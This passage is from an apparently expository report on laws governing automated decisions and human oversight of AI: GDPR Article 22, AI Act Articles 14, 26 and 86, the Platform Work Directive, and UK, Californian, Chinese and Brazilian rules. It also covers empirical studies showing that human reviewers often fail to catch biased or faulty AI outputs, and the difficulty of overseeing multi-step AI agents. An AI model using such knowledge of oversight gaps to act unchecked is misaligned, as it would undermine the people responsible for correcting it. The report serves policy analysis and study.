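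The Presidency issued a third draft on 21 May and considered that governments had converged on most of the GDPR provisions, according to a Council of the European Union progress report. Governments were due to agree a position at the end of June, but AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* reports that Germany and seven other states asked for more time. National ambassadors examined another compromise on 7 October but did not adopt it. They agreed the Council's negotiating mandate, document 14756/26, on 21 October, after the Presidency had strengthened the protection of trade secrets (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*).

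The mandate is not law, and negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only when Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by late October. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rijo reports that the privacy organisation noyb counted 248 from the centre-right EPP group that it thought would weaken privacy.

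Another part of the package would affect automated decisions indirectly. The right to an explanation is part of the right of access, and the Commission proposed letting companies refuse access requests from people who abuse that right for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might then have refused to give a driver the reasons for a deactivation if the driver wanted them to fight a dismissal. The Council of the European Union's February draft would instead require the company to demonstrate that the person had an abusive intention. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) cites a European Trade Union Institute study that found the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. The Commission had not carried out a comprehensive impact assessment beforehand.

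### The British alternative

The United Kingdom has gone further than the Commission proposed. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Rijo explains that organisations may now take most significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards. They no longer need a contract, an authorising law or explicit consent, and can usually rely on an ordinary ground for processing data, such as their legitimate interests. The Munich court's argument for SCHUFA, which fails under the EU's Article 22, would be much more likely to succeed in Britain.

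Article 22A puts the test of meaningful human involvement in the statute, whereas in the EU it comes from guidelines. Article 22B keeps a prohibition, with exceptions, for decisions based on special category data. Under Article 22C, organisations must inform people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful, so a government could tighten or loosen the rule without a new act of Parliament.

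The two systems differ little for a bank that clearly meets the EU's contract exception, since both require it to offer human review on request. The British duty to tell people about the decision even improves on Article 22(3), whose safeguards don't include one. The difference is large for a credit agency that has no contract with the people it scores, and for a lender that could easily have employees assess its applications. An EU lender that cannot show that automation is necessary, and has no other exception, must have someone properly review every refusal, while a British lender has to review only the refusals that applicants challenge.

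## The rule as a model for human oversight of AI

Article 22 no longer applies once a competent employee has properly reviewed a case. Later laws keep its idea that a person should take responsibility for a serious decision, and several extend it to decisions that people make with the help of software. The most detailed of these laws is the EU's AI Act of 2024. Its main requirements concern high-risk AI systems, including many that employers use to screen applicants, lenders use to assess credit and public authorities use to assess benefit claims.

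The GDPR places the duties under Article 22 on the controller. The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. This makes practical sense because a bank can train its staff but can't redesign a purchased system that shows them only a score.

### Oversight in the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's provision on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which Article 22 does not mention, although the Commission had worried about it in 1992. However, people can be aware of a bias without resisting it, and Article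 14 sets no test of whether overseers resist it.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider a double check disproportionate, although a false match in these areas can do some of the worst damage.

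The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' duties. Overseers need competence, training, authority and support, which is close to what the 2018 guidelines require of a reviewer under Article 22. But deployers may organise their own resources, and the article sets no minimum time per case. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III makes or helps to make decisions about them. The article uses Article 22's wording in a rule for the police, who may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely" on software that identifies people in recorded footage.

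Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation. It uses the same threshold as Article 22 of the GDPR, legal or similarly significant effects, but omits the word "solely". According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. People have this right if they consider that the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. An applicant refused by a bank employee after a real review could still use Article 86 if the employee relied on a high-risk system.

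AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the right to explanation in Article 86 to have limited practical effect, partly because its GDPR equivalent overshadows it. Article 86 applies only where EU law provides no other such right, but it still covers the many decisions that people help to make. A bigger weakness is the lack of a right to contest the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that had campaigned for the article, insists that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions. To do so, they would have to rely on other law, such as the rules on discrimination or consumer credit.

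Credit scoring may also cause problems when an agency runs the scoring system and a bank receives only the score. The agency could argue that it took no decision, and the bank could argue that it did not deploy the system. Since the SCHUFA judgment, the GDPR right covers the applicant if the bank draws strongly on the score, but if the bank weighs the score among other evidence, the applicant may have no right against either the bank or the agency.

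| | GDPR, Art. 22 | AI Act, Art. 14 | AI Act, Art. 26 | AI Act, Art. 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | High-risk AI system, whether or not a person decides | Use of a high-risk AI system | Decision based on the output of most Annex III systems, with effects as in Art. 22 and a perceived harm |
| **Who bears the duty** | Controller | Provider | Deployer | Deployer |
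| **Before or after the decision** | Both: prohibition before, safeguards after | Before: design of the system | Before and during use | After |
| **Remedy for the person** | Human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest | No individual review; complaint to an authority | Notice of the system's use; complaint to an authority | Explanation, but no right to a new decision |

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 but were postponed because technical standards and national supervisory structures were late (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The European Parliament approved the amending regulation in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council adopted it on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July (Garrigues, *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published, redefining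 deadlines*). The articles will now apply to the systems in Annex III, such as those for recruitment and credit, from 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the postponement did not affect. According to the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed. A deployer could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, and a claimant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. The claimant's reading would at least give the August 2026 date some effect.

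Even when the duties apply, authorities will find it hard to check whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests don't easily fit such requirements. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but needs evidence from real or simulated cases to tell whether anyone would press it in time. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, finds that both laws neglect the quality of oversight and the overseers' place in the wider organisation.

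### Platform work

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, known as the Platform Work Directive, goes further than Article 22 for people who find work through apps. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, with no exception for contracts, consent or short suspensions. Uber's argument that its fraud suspensions were usually brief might help it under Article 22, but it would not excuse an automated suspension under the directive.

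A 2024 European Union directive defines automated decision-making systems to include software that takes "or support[s]" significant decisions, including decisions on pay and working time. Its rules on managing workers by algorithm protect the self-employed as well as employees. Some of these rules apply even if a manager makes every final decision. For example, a platform may not use such systems to process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations.

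Platforms must also employ enough competent people to oversee their systems, and must protect them from dismissal or discipline for overriding the software. Article 22 does not address this pressure on reviewers. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks, while the GDPR allows a month or more. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

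Member states had to enact all this by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to an EUobserver survey reported in Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had enacted parts of it, and about ten states had finished consultations or published plans. Germany had not published a draft by late September, when the Bundesrat, which represents the country's federal states, asked the government for a bill (Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026)). On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

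The delay matters because a directive does not normally bind a private company until national law puts it into effect. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can, but if an algorithm closes a courier's account in Germany tomorrow, the courier will still depend mainly on Article 22. The courier will have to show that the decision was solely automated and serious enough for the article to apply, whereas in Italy the first question is whether a person made the decision.

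### California, China and Brazil

California's privacy regulator has adopted an opt-out instead of a prohibition. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use software in place of human judgement for significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing or jobs, must tell people beforehand and generally let them refuse. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. This is close to Tosoni's reading of Article 22, that the rule applies only when someone invokes it. Part of the objection to that reading does not apply in California, because businesses must tell people about the choice first.

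Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, regulates the result of automated decisions as well as the procedure. Companies must ensure that outcomes are fair and may not use automated decisions to impose unreasonable differences in price or other terms of trade. When a decision has a major effect on them, people can also demand an explanation, and they can refuse the decision if software alone made it. The duty of fairness applies whether or not anyone refuses, so an online shop can't escape it by having an employee approve its prices.

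Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests. The version enacted in 2018 required a natural person to conduct the review. A provisional measure deleted that requirement, and in 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed Congress's attempt to restore human review. The text therefore seems to allow a company to automate the review as well. If a company withholds its criteria as a trade secret, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

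### Whether a human reviewer improves the decision

Most of these laws assume that a competent person will catch at least some of the software's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green tested that assumption against existing research. Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted solely automated decisions, while others stressed officials' discretion or demanded "meaningful" human input. The evidence suggested that people could not perform the oversight these policies expected. Green also argued that the policies make matters worse, because having a reviewer makes a faulty tool seem legitimate and shifts responsibility away from those who chose it.

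Green proposed requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that case before approving the tool. Few laws require anything like this. Article 14 comes closest by making oversight part of the design, but it does not require providers to show experimentally that overseers will catch errors.

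The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, has since run an experiment on this point. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) recruited about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received recommendations from a generic system that discriminated, and others from one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

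The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, although the participants' own prejudices still influenced those decisions. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the study concluded that they needed guidance on when to override a recommendation. The experiment lacked the consequences of real lending or hiring decisions, but its participants came from the professions the law relies on. The result suggests that correcting the system reduces discrimination more than having a person review its recommendations.

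Wilson and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in the United States. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, 528 people chose between job candidates of different ethnicities for 16 occupations. They selected the groups at equal rates without AI or with neutral recommendations, but biased recommendations from a simulated system made their decisions less fair. When the system favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. In some conditions, the recommendations influenced even people who considered them low-quality or unimportant.

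There is also evidence that human reviewers can catch a system's errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied an American child protection hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They took the calls and could consult records, which gave them information that could help them notice a wrong score. A bank employee who sees only a score does not have this kind of information.

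Even a well-informed reviewer may not help if the software is better at the task. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI to begin with. As systems improve, fewer tasks will meet that condition, and the case for human review will have to rest less on accuracy.

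### A right to a human decision

The legal scholar Aziz Huq thinks the other grounds also fail. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which is mainly about public bodies in the United States, he finds no general justification for such a right. Huq argues that people make errors and discriminate, and that they too judge individuals by generalising from others. Their reasons can be as obscure as a model's, since officials may not know what really swayed them. A hearing is valuable, but an agency can collect a person's evidence without having an official make the final decision.

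Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Roughly, this is a decision by a system whose designers have dealt adequately with error, privacy and discrimination. On this view, a borrower rejected by a badly tested model should be able to demand a better model, since a tired employee reviewing the file might make a worse decision.

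One reply is that dignity does not depend on accuracy. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), argue that in a democracy those who judge should also be open to judgement. Unlike a program, a judge who sentences someone could one day be tried too. The argument is persuasive for criminal courts, where the French law of 1978 was also strictest. It is weaker for a phone contract, since many customers would prefer an instant, correct answer to having a stranger assess their finances.

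Defenders of human decisions also appeal to accountability, because an employee can answer for a decision and suffer consequences for it. Green's work points to the danger that blaming a junior employee will protect the manager who bought a faulty system and allowed the employee two minutes per file. A company can be liable for its software even if no individual decided the case, as with the fine on Uber.

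The reply based on contestability fits the experiments better. Kaminski and Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), defend a right to challenge automated decisions as a matter of due process. Someone who contests a refusal can supply facts that the software lacked. The reviewer then has a reason to doubt the output and independent evidence to test it against, much like the hotline staff. Huq could accept most of this, because it supports a human appeal and leaves open who decides first. But an appeal, unlike a prohibition, does not help people who never challenge the decision.

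### AI agents and harms to groups

All sides of this argument assume one decision about one person. Article 22 rests on the same assumption, because it protects a data subject against "a decision", and the GDPR applies only to personal data. The assumption fits AI agents poorly, since an agent is a system that receives a goal and carries out many steps towards it, such as searching, writing messages and using other software.

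A company might tell an agent to fill a vacancy. The agent chooses three websites for the advertisement, searches for suitable people, contacts 40 of them and gives a manager a shortlist of five. The manager interviews all five and chooses carefully. Someone the agent found but left off the shortlist may have a claim under Article 22, because in SCHUFA the CJEU treated an earlier step as the decision when it largely determined the result. But the claimant must identify that step and show that it affected them seriously. This is even harder for someone who never saw the advertisement, because the agent may have processed no data about them at all.

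The AI Act avoids part of the problem because its duties attach to the system. Annex III includes AI for targeting job advertisements and filtering applications, so Article 14 can apply without a separate decision about each person. The oversight powers listed in Article 14 suit AI agents less well. A manager who must approve hundreds of steps will soon approve them without reading, and a stop button doesn't recall messages the agent has already sent. Oversight may have to concentrate on the steps that are hard to reverse, and the Act leaves providers and deployers to identify them.

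Classification is also awkward, because it depends largely on the provider's intended purpose for the system. A general-purpose agent may not be high-risk when a company buys it, but under Article 25, a company that uses such a system for a high-risk purpose can become its provider, with the duty to design oversight into it. A small employer that uses a general-purpose agent for recruitment could therefore be required to design oversight into software it cannot redesign.

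An AI system can harm a group without making a decision about any individual. For example, an agent that plans a retailer's deliveries from each district's sales figures might withdraw the service from several poor areas. The residents would pay more or travel further, but the agent may have used no personal data. No resident would have received a decision to contest, so a human reviewer assigned to individual complaints would have none to review. Alessandro Mantelero argued in *Personal Data for Decisional Purposes in the Age of Analytics* (2016) that data protection needs a collective dimension for such cases. Discrimination law can cover some of them if the residents share a protected characteristic such as ethnicity, but poverty alone often isn't one.
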